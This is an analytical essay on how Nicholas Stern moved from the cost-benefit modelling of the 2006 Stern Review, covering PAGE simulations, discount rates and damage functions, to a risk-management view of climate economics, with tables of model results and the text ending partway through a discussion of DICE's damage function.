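# Nicholas Stern's shift from cost-benefit modeling to risk management in climate economics, and what it implies for calculations of AI risk

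## What the Stern Review calculated in 2006

In 2005 Gordon Brown, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, asked Nicholas Stern to review the economics of climate change. Stern, a British economist and former chief economist of the World Bank, was head of the Government Economic Service at the time. His team's report of about 700 pages, *The Economics of Climate Change*, was published in October 2006 and soon became known as the Stern Review. Its main conclusion was that strong, early cuts in greenhouse gas emissions would cost much less than the damage they would prevent.

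Part of the Stern Review's case for cutting emissions came from a cost-benefit model. Stern later said that the Review had underestimated the risks, and over the following decade he turned against using such models to decide how much to cut. He proposed risk management instead, which means using many kinds of evidence to decide which outcomes are too dangerous to allow, then looking for a good way to avoid them. Economists have since begun to run cost-benefit calculations on the dangers of artificial intelligence, so his reasons for changing his mind are also useful there. To judge those reasons, we need to know what he and his team originally did.

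Frank Ackerman pointed out in *Debating Climate Economics* (2007) that nothing in Stern's career suggested he would write a radical report. The model at the centre of the dispute was also a familiar type, which economists had been building since the early 1990s.

### A chain from emissions to money

An integrated assessment model (IAM) joins a simple climate model to a simple model of the economy. In the model, economic activity produces emissions, which people can pay to reduce. Emissions raise the concentration of greenhouse gases in the air, though oceans and forests slowly absorb some of the carbon dioxide. Economists often measure all the gases together in parts per million of carbon dioxide equivalent (ppm CO2e). The concentration was about 280 ppm CO2e before industrialization and about 430 ppm CO2e when the Review appeared.

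Higher concentrations then raise the temperature, and each doubling brings roughly the same amount of long-run warming. Climate scientists call this amount the climate sensitivity and put it near 3°C, with a wide margin on either side. With a sensitivity of 3°C, a concentration of 450 ppm eventually leads to about 2°C of warming and 550 ppm to about 2.9°C. A damage function, an equation whose form Stern later criticized, converts the warming into a loss of output. Finally, the model uses a discount rate to reduce each future year's losses and adds them up to get their present value.

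The three best known of these models are DICE, which William Nordhaus built at Yale; FUND, which Richard Tol began; and PAGE, which Chris Hope developed at Cambridge. All three are small by the standards of climate science, so it is practical to run them thousands of times.

A modeller can enter a path of emissions into such a chain and calculate the damage. The modeller can also have the computer search for the path that leaves people best off, counting both the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from the emissions that remain. This search is called optimization, and Nordhaus designed DICE for it. Stern's team used PAGE in the first way, to estimate the cost of the damage from continuing without a climate policy.

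### A thousand runs and one percentage

The Review describes this work in Chapter 6. Many of PAGE's inputs are ranges instead of single numbers, including the climate sensitivity, how steeply damage rises with temperature, the warming at which a catastrophe becomes possible, and how much output it would destroy. In each run, the computer draws one value from every range and works through the chain of calculations to 2200. The team ran the model a thousand times, producing a thousand different futures for the same emissions. The ranges came from earlier literature, so the team's contribution was how it combined and valued existing estimates of damage.

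To condense the thousand model runs into one figure, the team used a method Stern had developed with James Mirrlees in 1972. For each run, they converted each year's consumption per head into utility (a measure of how much good that consumption does people), discounted it and added up the years. They averaged these totals over all the runs, then found the level of consumption today that would give the same utility as that average if it grew at a steady rate forever without risk. They did this once with climate damage and once without, and reported the percentage gap between the two levels.

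The Review's phrase "now and forever" meant that the whole uncertain future of climate damage was as bad, by the team's measure, as a 5 percent cut in consumption that started at once and never ended. It did not mean that climate change had already made the world poorer by 5 percent in 2006. Dietz, Hope and Ranger (2007), in *Some economics of 'dangerous' climate change*, described the headline result as equivalent to a one-off, permanent loss of 5 to 20 percent of average consumption per head.

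The team ran PAGE with two climate scenarios and three sets of damages. The table gives the mean loss for each combination as a percentage of consumption, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets.

| Damages included | Baseline climate | High climate |
|---|---|---|
| Market impacts only | 2.1 (0.3 to 5.9) | 2.5 (0.3 to 7.5) |
| Market impacts and risk of catastrophe | 5.0 (0.6 to 12.3) | 6.9 (0.9 to 16.5) |
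| Market impacts, catastrophe and non-market impacts | 10.9 (2.2 to 27.4) | 14.4 (2.7 to 32.6) |

The lower headline figure, a 5 percent loss, covers market impacts (on farming, energy use, coastal land and so on) and a risk of catastrophe under the baseline climate. Adding direct effects on health and the environment, which have no market price, raises the loss to about 11 percent. The "high climate" adds feedbacks in which warming weakens the natural uptake of carbon and releases methane from thawing ground, raising the loss to 14.4 percent. The final step to 20 percent accounts for much of the damage falling on poor regions, where a lost dollar hurts more. The team judged that this could raise the total by more than a quarter. Unlike the other additions, this was a rough adjustment made outside the PAGE runs, and increasing 14.4 percent by exactly a quarter gives only 18 percent.

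The headline range runs from the mean estimate under a narrower account of the damage to the mean under a fuller one, so it does not measure the model's uncertainty. The spread within a single cell of the table is much wider.

The Stern Review estimated that stabilizing concentrations at 500 to 550 ppm CO2e would cost around 1 percent of world GDP a year by 2050, though one of its methods gave a range from a net gain of 1 percent to a cost of 3.5 percent. The Review became famous for comparing this 1 percent with the 5 to 20 percent loss from inaction. The comparison is rough, because stabilization would still leave some of the damage in place, and because the 1 percent is a cost in a given year while the 5 to 20 percent combines centuries of losses into one figure.

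Members of the Review team soon played down the model's part in the case. In *Reflections on the Stern Review (1)* (2007), they wrote that they had based the assessment first of all on a detailed analysis of physical impacts around the world, such as those on temperature, water, sea level and extreme events. They said the case rested "neither solely nor even primarily" on adding up the damage, and they described aggregate modelling over centuries as inevitably a gross simplification. This is a fair account of the Review, which has long chapters on those impacts. But the figure that people quoted, 5 to 20 percent, came from the model.

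### The discount rate

In PAGE's fullest variant, mean losses of output are 0.4 percent in 2060, 2.9 percent in 2100 and 13.8 percent in 2200. The Review treats these losses as equivalent to losing 14.4 percent starting today, even though they stay under 3 percent for the rest of this century. This is partly because averaging utility gives extra weight to the runs that turn out badly, but mostly because of how the Review discounts the future.

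The standard formula for the discount rate is

s = δ + ηg

where s is the rate at which a cost or benefit loses present value each year. The term δ, the pure rate of time preference, marks down the welfare of future people only because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption per head is g. The elasticity of marginal utility, η, is a number for how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer: with η = 1 an extra dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich, and with η = 2 a quarter as much. In these models η also measures aversion to risk.

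The formula comes from comparing the good a dollar will do in year t with the good it does now. If consumption per head grows at the rate g, people in year t are richer by a factor of e^(gt), which multiplies the good an extra dollar does by e^(−ηgt). Pure time preference multiplies it by a further e^(−δt). The product is e^(−(δ + ηg)t), so the dollar loses value at the rate δ + ηg.

Stern's team used δ = 0.1 percent, η = 1 and a typical growth rate of g = 1.3 percent, which gives a discount rate of 0.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 1.4 percent a year. This figure is a simplification, because they valued utility along each run separately, and the implied rate was lower in runs where damage slowed growth. They set δ above zero only because humanity might go extinct before it could enjoy the benefits. A 0.1 percent annual chance of extinction compounds to nearly 10 percent over a century.

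A loss of 100 a century from today, discounted at 1.4 percent a year, has a present value of 100 / 1.014^100, or about 25. At 4.5 percent, which is closer to the return on investment that many of Stern's critics wanted to use, it is about 1.2. Someone who discounts at the lower rate should be willing to pay twenty times as much to prevent the same loss. For a loss two centuries away, the values are 6.2 and 0.015, and the ratio is about 400.

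Most of the discount at 1.4 percent comes from growth. People whose consumption grows by 1.3 percent a year are 3.6 times as rich after a century, which alone reduces the 100 to 27.5, and δ removes only the last 2.5. But the Review expressed losses as *shares* of consumption, so with η = 1 the growth term drops out and only δ discounts the distant future. A 5 percent loss to a rich person then counts exactly as much as a 5 percent loss to a poor one, because the rich person loses more dollars but each dollar matters proportionally less.

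With a constant population the sum is short enough to write out. If climate change takes a share d(t) of consumption in year t, the equivalent permanent loss L satisfies

ln(1 − L) = Σ w(t) · ln(1 − d(t))

where the weights w(t) add up to one and shrink at the rate δ from one year to the next. When δ is 0.1 percent they shrink so slowly that about 82 percent of the total weight falls after 2200, the year in which the PAGE runs stop. For the time after that, the team assumed steady growth from whatever point each run had reached, so the losses of 2200 carry on for ever. When δ is 1 percent, only about 14 percent of the weight lies beyond 2200.

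The choice of δ has a large effect on the results. With δ at 0.1 percent, a simplified reconstruction of the Review's fullest variant gave a mean loss of 10.7 percent, compared with 14.4 percent in the Review itself. Raising δ to 1 percent reduced the reconstruction's loss to 3.7 percent. The loss was 1.8 percent with δ at 2 percent, and 1.1 percent with δ at 3 percent, which is close to the Review's figure for the cost of action.

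Economists argued over this choice more than over anything else in the Review. Nordhaus and others held that the discount rate should match the returns people actually earn on investments, since money spent on cutting emissions could be invested at those returns instead and leave future generations richer. Stern's side answered that people not yet born have no part in today's markets, and that being born later is no reason for someone's welfare to count for less. Martin Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, took a middle position. He was sceptical of the Review's very low rate but also thought economists were much less sure of the right rate than they commonly admit.

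### The social cost of carbon

Modellers can also use a model of the damage from all emissions to calculate the social cost of carbon, which is the present value of the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. They run the model once on a given path of emissions and again with an extra tonne in the first year, then discount the differences in damage in all later years and add them up.

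Stern's team estimated the social cost of carbon at $85 per tonne of carbon dioxide without climate policy. Dietz and colleagues quote the same estimate as around $312 per tonne of carbon, since a tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Readers who miss the difference in units can easily think the two figures disagree.

The figure depends on the emissions path as well as the discount rate. On a path that stabilized concentrations between 450 and 550 ppm CO2e, the Stern Review's estimate fell to between $25 and $30 a tonne, because an extra tonne does less harm in a cooler world. The Review compared the damage from a tonne with the cost of avoiding it, and estimated that moving to the stabilization path would have a net benefit of about $2.5 trillion in present value.

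### The Review's target and Nordhaus's optimum

The Review recommended stabilizing greenhouse gases at between 450 and 550 ppm CO2e. This meant cutting emissions in 2050 by 60 to 85 percent from the baseline, the level they would otherwise have reached. Because baseline emissions were projected to roughly double by mid-century, this meant cutting emissions to about 25 to 70 percent below their level when the Review was written.

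The team chose this range by judgment rather than by optimization, drawing on PAGE, the physical evidence, and separate estimates of what emissions cuts would cost. They reasoned that going above 550 ppm would substantially raise the risk of very harmful impacts while saving comparatively little money, and that a target below 450 ppm would require very expensive changes in the near term and might already be out of reach.

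Nordhaus used DICE to calculate an optimal path for emissions. In the optimal run he published in *A Question of Balance* in 2008, emissions in 2050 are about 25 percent below the baseline. Deeper cuts come later in the century, once people are richer and can cut emissions more cheaply. Warming reaches about 2.6°C in 2100 and keeps rising after that. The optimal carbon price starts at about $27 per tonne of carbon in 2005, or a little over $7 per tonne of carbon dioxide. In an optimum of this kind, the carbon price equals the social cost of carbon, because emissions fall to the point where avoiding one more tonne would cost as much as the damage from that tonne.

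The gap between a cut of 25 percent and a cut of 60 to 85 percent is large, even allowing for the fact that the DICE figure covers only carbon dioxide from industry. Much of the gap comes from discounting. When Nordhaus put the Review's values for δ and η into DICE and changed nothing else, the optimal cut for 2015 rose from about 14 percent to more than 50 percent.

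## Stern's admissions that the Review underestimated the risks, 2007 to 2013

Nordhaus's optimum implied that the Stern Review had asked for too much too soon. By the time Nordhaus published it, Stern was moving toward the opposite view. On 4 January 2008, fourteen months after the Review appeared, he said in his Richard T. Ely Lecture to the American Economic Association that his team had probably underestimated the risks. He repeated this in speeches and interviews over the next five years.

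Stern was admitting three separate things in these statements, though newspapers usually reported them as one confession: that the scientific outlook had worsened since 2006, that the Review's model had been too mild, and that its wording had been too soft. Only the second is a reason to stop relying on the model, because economists can put worse scientific findings into the same model, and blunter wording needs no new analysis.

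### The Ely Lecture

In *The Economics of Climate Change*, the printed text of the lecture, Stern (2008) put risk "at the core of the issue". He began with estimates of how much the world would eventually warm if greenhouse gases settled at various concentrations, based on models from Britain's Hadley Centre. The table gives the percentage chance of exceeding each of three temperatures, measured relative to the pre-industrial level.

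| Concentration (ppm CO2e) | Above 3°C | Above 4°C | Above 5°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| 500 | 44 | 11 | 3 |
| 550 | 69 | 24 | 7 |
| 650 | 94 | 58 | 24 |
| 750 | 99 | 82 | 47 |

Without a climate policy, Stern expected greenhouse gas concentrations to reach about 750 ppm or more by the end of the century, which would make the chance of eventually passing 5°C of warming nearly 50%. The world was last that warm 35 to 55 million years ago, when alligators lived near the North Pole. He thought such warming would very probably be disastrous, causing huge movements of population and the conflict that often follows, and that it was extremely difficult to estimate the damage plausibly. He thought economists who tried to do so by comparing warm and cool places today, such as Florida and Massachusetts, were missing the point.

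Stern used the table to choose a target. Letting concentrations settle at 650 ppm instead of 550 would raise the chance of passing 5°C from 7 to 24 percent, and staying below 550 would cost around 1 percent of world GDP a year. He concluded that 550 was the highest level anyone should contemplate. He then worked out an emissions path that would stay within that limit and set the carbon price at the cost per tonne of the most expensive emissions cut the path required, around $30 per tonne of carbon dioxide. He used the social cost of carbon only as a final check, because he thought it was too sensitive to assumptions about the distant future to base a policy on.

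Stern still gave models like PAGE what he called a supplementary role. He compared them with the models of whole economies that economists use to estimate the effects of a tariff. Those models have firmer foundations than climate models do, yet most economists would not rest the case for a trade policy mainly on them.

He then used PAGE to show how much its estimate of the cost of climate change depends on the exponent in its damage function. The model calculates damage as A × T^γ, where T is the rise in temperature, A sets the scale and the exponent γ controls how steeply damage climbs. Doubling the warming multiplies damage by 4 when γ = 2, by about 5.7 when γ = 2.5 and by 8 when γ = 3. The next table gives the cost for each exponent and for three values of η, the elasticity of marginal utility. As in the Review, the cost is a permanent percentage loss of consumption. The brackets show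 the 5th and 95th percentiles.

| Damage exponent γ | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.4 (2.2 to 22.8) | 6.0 (1.7 to 14.1) | 3.3 (0.9 to 7.8) |
| 2.5 | 16.5 (3.2 to 37.8) | 10.0 (2.3 to 24.5) | 5.2 (1.1 to 13.2) |
| 3 | 33.3 (4.5 to 73.0) | 29.3 (3.0 to 57.2) | 29.1 (1.7 to 35.1) |

The top left cell is close to the Review's main case. Raising γ from 2 to 3 triples the loss when η is 1 and makes it almost nine times as large when η is 2. Changing η has a large effect when γ is 2 but hardly any when γ is 3. A higher η gives less weight to losses that fall on richer descendants, but more weight to futures in which people end up poor. When γ is 3, there are presumably enough of those futures that the two effects nearly cancel. The figure of 29.1 is near the top of its interval, which suggests that a small number of disastrous runs account for much of it.

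Stern said that the Review had probably underestimated the risk of high damages, "perhaps by 50 percent or more", a figure he got by comparing the first two rows of the table. The loss rises by 58 to 67 percent from the first row to the second, depending on η. But he also said that, with hindsight, he would have moved the main case diagonally down the table, raising both γ and η. One step along that diagonal leaves the model's headline loss almost unchanged, at 10.0 percent, and a second step nearly triples it, to 29.1 percent. Stern did not say how far he would go. His estimate of "50 percent or more" holds only if η stays fixed.

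Stern found support for the steeper exponents in Weitzman's recent work on fat tails, which are probability distributions where the likelihood of extreme outcomes falls only slowly as the outcomes get worse. Weitzman had shown that such tails can make the expected damage infinite. Stern called the argument powerful and persuasive, and thought it raised questions about using expected utility for this problem at all.

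### The statements to the press

The lecture had reached economists, and the public heard of Stern's change of view on 16 April 2008, when he spoke at an energy conference in London. *Stern warns that climate change is far worse than 2006 estimate* (Fortson, 2008) quoted him as saying that "we badly underestimated the degree of damages and the risks". In remarks that week, quoted in Oil Change International's *Stern* (2008), he said that emissions were growing faster than he had thought and that the planet was absorbing less of them. He told the Financial Times, in *Stern takes bleaker view on warming* (2008), that the Review had underestimated both the probability of large temperature increases and the damage they would do. Data published since October 2006 had changed his mind, and the newspaper pointed to the 2007 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the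 United Nations body that reviews climate science.

In that interview he stood by his estimate that action would cost about 1 percent of GDP, but ten weeks later he doubled it. Jowit and Wintour (2008), in *Cost of tackling global climate change has doubled, warns Stern*, reported a speech he gave in London on 25 June, in which he said that faster climate change called for a limit below 500 ppm and that meeting it would cost around 2 percent of GDP. Their article gives the Review's original target in one place as a range of 450 to 550 ppm, which is correct, and in another as a ceiling of 550. Stern's new limit was in the middle of that range, so the Review had already allowed for it.

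He said the new limit would cut the chance of 5°C of warming from 50 percent to 3 percent. These numbers match his Ely table, where they are the chances at 750 ppm and 500 ppm, so he was comparing the new limit with no climate policy. Moving the limit from 550 to 500 ppm lowers the chance only from 7 to 3 percent, and the second 1 percent of GDP would pay for this smaller reduction.

The tighter target may not explain the whole increase in cost. In January Stern had said that around 1 percent of GDP could keep concentrations well below 550 ppm "and ideally below 500ppm". Izundu (2008), in *Global warming risks underestimated, Stern report says*, reported a figure of 1.5 percent for 500 ppm from the April conference, and in June the figure was 2 percent. These round, mostly spoken numbers all lie well within the Review's margin of error, but they suggest that his estimate for roughly the same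 limit was rising too.

On 12 March 2009 he addressed a congress of about 2,000 climate scientists at the University of Copenhagen. According to The Independent, he said again that he had underestimated the risks and the damage, and that politicians did not yet understand how devastating a rise of 4, 5 or 6°C could be. This time he partly blamed the scientists. According to AFP's *Scientists must raise climate alarm* (2009), he told them they had published plenty about warming of 2 and 3°C but had failed to tell people clearly what 4 or 5°C would be like.

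Stern made his best-known admission at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2013, in an interview reprinted in Our World's *Nicholas Stern*: "Looking back, I underestimated the risks." His reasons were much the same as in 2008: the planet was absorbing less carbon than expected, emissions were rising strongly, and some effects were arriving early. He said the world was "on track for something like four" degrees, and that he would have been "a bit more blunt" had he known how things would develop. The forecast departed less from his earlier views than the headlines suggested, since in the Ely Lecture he had already put the chance of eventually passing 5°C without a climate policy at about 50 percent.

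In early April 2013, *We still haven't explained how bad climate change is going to get* (Keating, 2013) quoted Stern as saying that the Review's story "wasn't strong enough in terms of describing the risks". His emphasis changed in a speech at the International Monetary Fund in Washington that month. Scientific American's *Climate Change Worse Than Expected, Argues Lord Stern* reported some of his earlier reasons, including emissions at the top end of the Review's projections, but much of the speech concerned what the models leave out. He said friends in Pakistan thought the 2010 floods had set development back twenty years. A country that suffers such a setback every ten years goes backwards, he said, and economic scenarios did not allow for future generations being poorer than the present one.

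### Worse science, a mild model and soft wording

In the Ely Lecture, Stern made four admissions, only some of them new: the Review had been too cautious in its inputs for the growth of emissions, the carbon cycle, the climate sensitivity, and the damage from a given temperature.

Emissions are the best example of new evidence. The Review's model runs used the second highest of the IPCC's four main scenarios. The economist Ross Garnaut, who was leading a climate review in Australia, had since argued that the highest was more realistic, mainly because China and India were growing so fast on coal. The Review's "high climate" runs had also allowed for some carbon cycle effects, but by 2008 Stern thought these were small compared with what scientists had come to fear. Even so, emissions in 2013 were still within the Review's projections, though at the top end.

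Every value that PAGE drew for the climate sensitivity lay within the range that the IPCC called only "likely", meaning that it had about two chances in three of containing the true value. Yet another chapter of the Review printed most of the Hadley Centre's probabilities, which included a much larger chance of extreme warming. The team had also tried a higher sensitivity in PAGE but had not published the results. In the lecture Stern said that one of those unpublished scenarios might now be "of real relevance".

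The Review's damage estimates looked doubtful even without new climate science. Its model assumed that 5°C of warming would reduce GDP by about 5 percent on average, while other chapters described what such warming might do to water supplies, food and coastlines. In *Why economic analysis supports strong action on climate change* (2008), Simon Dietz, an economist on the Review team, and Stern attributed this mismatch to their decision to keep the model's inputs within the ranges of the existing literature, which they said prevented the modelling from reflecting newly emerging risks. They conceded that the modelling was "perhaps too cautious".

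The 2006 Review already contained evidence for a more serious view of the risks, but the team had left much of it out of the model. This admission weakens the case for cost-benefit modelling more than the others do, because a modeller who follows good practice and takes each input from published work can still produce a figure that contradicts the physical evidence in the same report.

We learn less from Stern's remarks about his wording, because they concern how he should have presented the risks and would apply equally to a report without a model. In April 2008 he replied to people who had accused him of scaremongering, "If anything, I was too reticent," and he made similar comments at Davos and to Keating.

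### The insurance premium

Dietz and Stern also wrote that the Review's main argument was a comparison between the separate physical risks of climate change (to water, food, health and so on) and the cost of specific ways to cut emissions. They described the choice for policymakers as whether it is worth paying an insurance premium, equal to the cost of stabilizing concentrations, to reduce those risks. Policymakers can answer that without first converting hunger, migration and lost species into a single sum of money. In April 2008 Stern used a similar phrase, "buying down risk".

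The argument depends on the cost of stabilizing the climate being much less uncertain than the cost of unchecked climate change. Dietz and Stern put the cost of stabilizing at 550 ppm at 1 percent of GDP, give or take 3 percentage points. The cost of unchecked climate change could reach "many tens of percent" of GDP by the middle of the next century. If stabilizing would cost a few percent of GDP at worst and could prevent ruinous losses, a cautious person should pay for it, even without knowing the exact odds.

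John Weyant, an energy economist, thought the premium might be as high as 10 percent of GDP. Dietz and Stern replied that abatement would then have to cost an average of $1,000 per tonne of carbon dioxide, far more than most low-emission technologies cost. But they had just calculated that cutting 40 billion tonnes a year at $100 a tonne would cost $4 trillion, or 3.6 percent of GDP, so 10 percent of GDP implies only about $280 a tonne. They seem to have confused tonnes of carbon dioxide with tonnes of carbon, for which $1,000 is about right. In a footnote on the same calculation, they criticize another economist for this mistake. Weyant's figure is therefore harder to dismiss than they claimed, although a premium of 10 percent would still be small beside a loss of many tens of percent.

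Insurance is also an imperfect comparison because a householder who buys fire insurance gets the protection, while with climate change people alive now pay and people born much later benefit. If growth continues, those later people will be richer. The physicist Freeman Dyson, quoted in Prospect's *Nicholas Stern*, objected that cuts as deep as Stern's would impoverish several generations of Chinese citizens to make their descendants only slightly richer. Anyone who shares this view will think the premium is too high even if the risks are as large as Stern believed.

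Dietz and Stern's results show how much the case for strong action depends on both the risks and the weight given to future people. With the Review's low rate of pure time preference, η = 1 and the full spread of risks, PAGE gave a loss of 10.9 percent. Leaving out the uncertainty reduced the loss to 3.5 percent. Keeping the uncertainty but raising the rate of time preference to 1.5 percent and η to 2 reduced it to 1.1 percent. With both changes the loss was 0.6 percent, too low to justify strong action. The worst risks lie far in the future, so they add little to the estimated loss when the calculation gives little weight to the people who will face them.

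### Critics who thought the damages too high

While Stern was saying that the Review had understated the damage from climate change, some critics still argued that it had overstated it. Robert Mendelsohn, an environmental economist, argued that the Review overestimated the cost of climate change and underestimated the cost of cutting emissions. In earlier work, he and Tol had estimated losses of no more than 2 percent of GDP even for warming of 5 or 6°C. The former chancellor Nigel Lawson also thought the threat was exaggerated.

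Dietz and Stern answered that, for any given temperature, PAGE's damages were close to the middle of the range in other models. The Review's total was higher because it allowed for a wider spread of temperatures and gave extra weight to the worst outcomes. This is a good reply to the charge that the Review had departed from the published estimates, but it is less help in deciding whether those estimates were right, and by 2008 Stern himself thought them far too low for high temperatures. His admissions do not refute Mendelsohn, because they were disagreeing about 5°C of warming, which no human society has experienced, and neither man had data on its economic effects.

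### Continuity or change

Stern's team was already playing down the model in spring 2007, before he admitted that the Review had underestimated the risks. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2007), a reply to critics, they complained of the disproportionate attention given to "the small part of the Review devoted to such formal modelling". So they did not invent this account later to protect the Review from Stern's second thoughts. Some sympathetic economists also read the Review this way. *The Economics of Avoiding Dangerous Climate Change* (2008), a working paper from the Tyndall Centre, a British climate research group, interprets the Review as a claim that economists had misapplied traditional cost-benefit analysis to the climate.

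Mendelsohn and other critics nevertheless treated the modelled damages as the basis of the Review's conclusions. The Review had encouraged this by publicizing its comparison of a 5 to 20 percent loss with a 1 percent cost. A profile of Stern, Dialogue Earth's *The grey hero of the greens*, credits those two figures with winning the attention of British business leaders. Even in the Ely Lecture, after calling the models a supplement, Stern compared avoided damage of 9 to 10 percent with a cost of 1 percent and called it "a very good return", so other economists had reason to dispute the damage estimate.

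Dietz described the Review's approach more exactly in a 2008 report for the Committee on Climate Change, which advises the British government on its emissions targets. He called it "non-formalised cost-benefit analysis". The label fits Chapter 13, where the Review weighed the costs and benefits of different targets without using a formula to find the best one. The team considered possible limits from 750 ppm down to 400 and asked what each tightening would cost and what it would gain. They expressed the gains partly in money and partly as lower risks of things like food and water shortages, and they left the final balance to judgment.

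By that description, Stern's method in 2008 was much the same as in 2006. When he moved from 550 to 500 ppm, for example, he thought the risks had grown, judged that a lower limit was worth another 1 percent of GDP, and chose one inside the old range. His estimate of the danger changed most, and his opinion of the model changed with it. In the Ely Lecture he listed how a year of evidence and debate would have modified his views. The first change was that he saw a stronger case for assessing the risks separately and informally rather than with an aggregate model. He thought such models were particularly weak when economists used them for optimization.

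The claim of continuity is therefore fair about the Review's reasoning but too generous about its presentation. The Review chose its target by judgment from the start and would have kept it without the PAGE results, but it promoted the target to the public with a number from PAGE. In 2008 Stern ranked the two kinds of evidence more firmly than before, but he had not yet given up on the model. He was still suggesting better values for γ and η, which would make little sense unless he thought a model with the right inputs could usefully estimate the damage.

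## The 2013 critique of economic climate models

By 2013 Stern was no longer looking for better values of γ and η. In *The Structure of Economic Modeling of the Potential Impacts of Climate Change* (Stern 2013), he argued that economists had built low estimates of climate damage into the structure of their models. The Journal of Economic Literature published the paper that September alongside two others on the same subject, by Weitzman and by Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. All three distrusted the models' results, but they disagreed about what was wrong and what to do instead.

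Stern argued that climate scientists and economists were both underestimating the risks. Climate scientists left some of the most dangerous possibilities out of their models because they could not yet represent them well. Economists then added their own assumptions about growth, damage and risk to the scientists' results, and these assumptions came close to ruling out a catastrophe. Stern excused the scientists, who knew about the gaps and were working on them, but criticized his fellow economists much more harshly.

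### Effects missing from the science

Stern used 4°C of warming as his test case. He estimated that the emissions paths of the time gave a 20 to 60 percent chance of eventually exceeding it. The world has probably not been that warm for at least 10 million years. Modern humans have existed for perhaps 250,000 years. They developed farming and towns only in the last several thousand years, while the average temperature stayed within about 1.5°C either way.

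Climate models in 2013 generally left out the methane that thawing permafrost and the sea bed might release, the collapse of ice sheets on land, and many of the interactions between climate and ecosystems. They included some other dangers, such as the dieback of the Amazon forest, but may have understated them. Stern's best evidence that the models were too stable was that modellers generally cannot reproduce past abrupt changes, such as the rapid transformation of the once green Sahara 5,000 to 9,000 years ago, or can do so only by disturbing the model very strongly.

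Other researchers use the climate models to estimate effects on people, and Stern thought they concentrated on what they could calculate. Agriculture is about 15 percent of India's GDP, so if warming cut crop yields by 20 percent, a simple calculation would put the loss at 0.15 × 0.20, or 3 percent of GDP. This leaves out a changed monsoon, the loss of the Himalayan snow that feeds the rivers, summers too hot for people to survive outdoors, and the migration of everyone who could no longer live where they were. Stern thought mass migration, and the conflict it could cause, might be among the most important consequences of climate change. A peace treaty would not reverse the changes in climate that led to such a conflict.

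He admitted that nobody could say how much these missing effects would add, but he argued that nobody could be confident they were negligible, and that "omissions from a model should not imply omissions from the argument". This is hard to deny, but it does not establish the "gross underestimation" in the paper's subtitle. To show that the models are badly wrong, we would need to know roughly how large the missing effects are and how far people could adapt to them. Stern expected adaptation to be very difficult because the changes would come so quickly, but the case for *gross* underestimation depends on the economics.

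### Growth that warming cannot stop

Stern identified four assumptions that economists had hardly changed since they built the first economic climate models around 1990. Economists take the main cause of growth as given, make each year's damage depend only on that year's temperature, assume that damage stays modest even at high temperatures, and allow for only a narrow range of risks.

He started from a general statement that output H depends on capital K, labour N, land L, the date t and the temperature T. Modellers usually simplify this to

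H = f(t)(1 − D(T))F(K, N, L)

The function F gives the output that given amounts of capital, labour and land would produce with fixed technology. The term f(t) raises that output as technology improves. Modellers often set it to Ae^(gt), where A is a starting level and g is a growth rate they choose in advance. The damage function D(T) is the share of output lost at temperature T, so 1 − D(T) is the share that remains.

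Temperature does not appear in f(t), so people in the model keep inventing and learning at the same pace however hot the world becomes. It does not appear in F either, so warming does not directly destroy factories, ports or farmland. Warming can reduce capital only indirectly, because people who lose income save and invest less, and this effect is generally small. If the temperature rose by 5°C for fifty years and then fell back, output would return almost at once to where it would have been without the warming.

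The models also multiply the terms together, so damage takes a percentage off whatever growth has produced, and enough growth can make up for any percentage short of 100. Weitzman (2013), in *Tail-Hedge Discounting and the Social Cost of Carbon*, blamed this for much of the advice economists draw from such models to start slowly on cutting emissions, because it lets extra output compensate easily for extra heat.

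Stern illustrated the point with a table of output after a century, setting today's output at 100. The columns show how much output remains after different levels of climate damage.

| Growth rate | No loss | 5% loss | 10% loss | 20% loss | 50% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 270 | 256 | 243 | 216 | 135 |
| 2% a year | 724 | 688 | 652 | 579 | 362 |
| 3% a year | 1,922 | 1,826 | 1,730 | 1,538 | 961 |

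Every figure in the table is above 100, so people are richer than they are now in every case. After a century of 2 percent annual growth, losing half of all output to climate change would still leave about 360, or 3.6 times today's level. If climate change instead reduced the growth rate from 2 to 1 percent, output would reach only 270, which is worse than losing half. The difference widens with time. After two centuries, 2 percent growth takes output to about 5,250, or about 2,620 if half is lost, while 1 percent growth takes it to only about 730.

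Stern said that strong exogenous growth was "simply not credible" in a world of destroyed infrastructure, mass migration and war. He did not estimate how much warming would slow growth, and the fall from 2 to 1 percent is only an illustration. A defender of the usual assumption could point out that many countries devastated by the wars of the twentieth century recovered and went on growing. Stern would presumably reply that those wars ended, while a hostile climate could last for centuries. The table does not settle whether warming would slow growth, but it shows that the answer may matter more than the size of D(T). Modellers who write growth as f(t) assume that it would not.

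### Four repairs

To allow for lasting harm, Stern suggested four changes that use standard theories of production and growth.

- Warming could damage social, organizational or environmental capital, meaning the networks, institutions and natural systems that production depends on. Modellers would add these to F as further inputs, which storms, migration and conflict could destroy.
- It could destroy physical capital and land. If m(T) is the share that a year at temperature T destroys, only (1 − m(T))K of this year's capital is left for the next. A flooded town that people have to abandon is worth nothing to production from then on.
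- It could make surviving capital less productive. A dam and its canals may come through undamaged but be of little use if the river changes course or dries up. Productivity would then depend on past temperatures as well as the current one.
- It could slow down learning. Farmers and fishers learn from experience of fairly stable conditions, and much of that knowledge would lose its value if conditions changed radically. A country that spends its investment on repairs also learns less than one that spends it on new things.

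These changes would not all have the same effect. Suppose warming destroyed an extra 1 percent of capital every year. In a standard growth model, output would fall behind its old path for some decades, but as long as f(t) kept rising on its own, growth would eventually return to its former rate from a lower level. The model produces lasting stagnation or decline only if the damage keeps getting worse or affects f(t), through productivity or learning. The assumption about learning is therefore the most important of the four, and probably the hardest to measure. Economists have since built several of these changes into their models.

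Stern thought the repairs were worth making but would not be enough. A model that measures everything as one kind of output would still leave out many of the risks he cared about.

### The damage function in DICE

The third assumption, that damage is modest, is easiest to examine in Nordhaus's DICE. The damage function in the 2007 version is

D(T) = 1 − 1/(1 + 0.002838T²)

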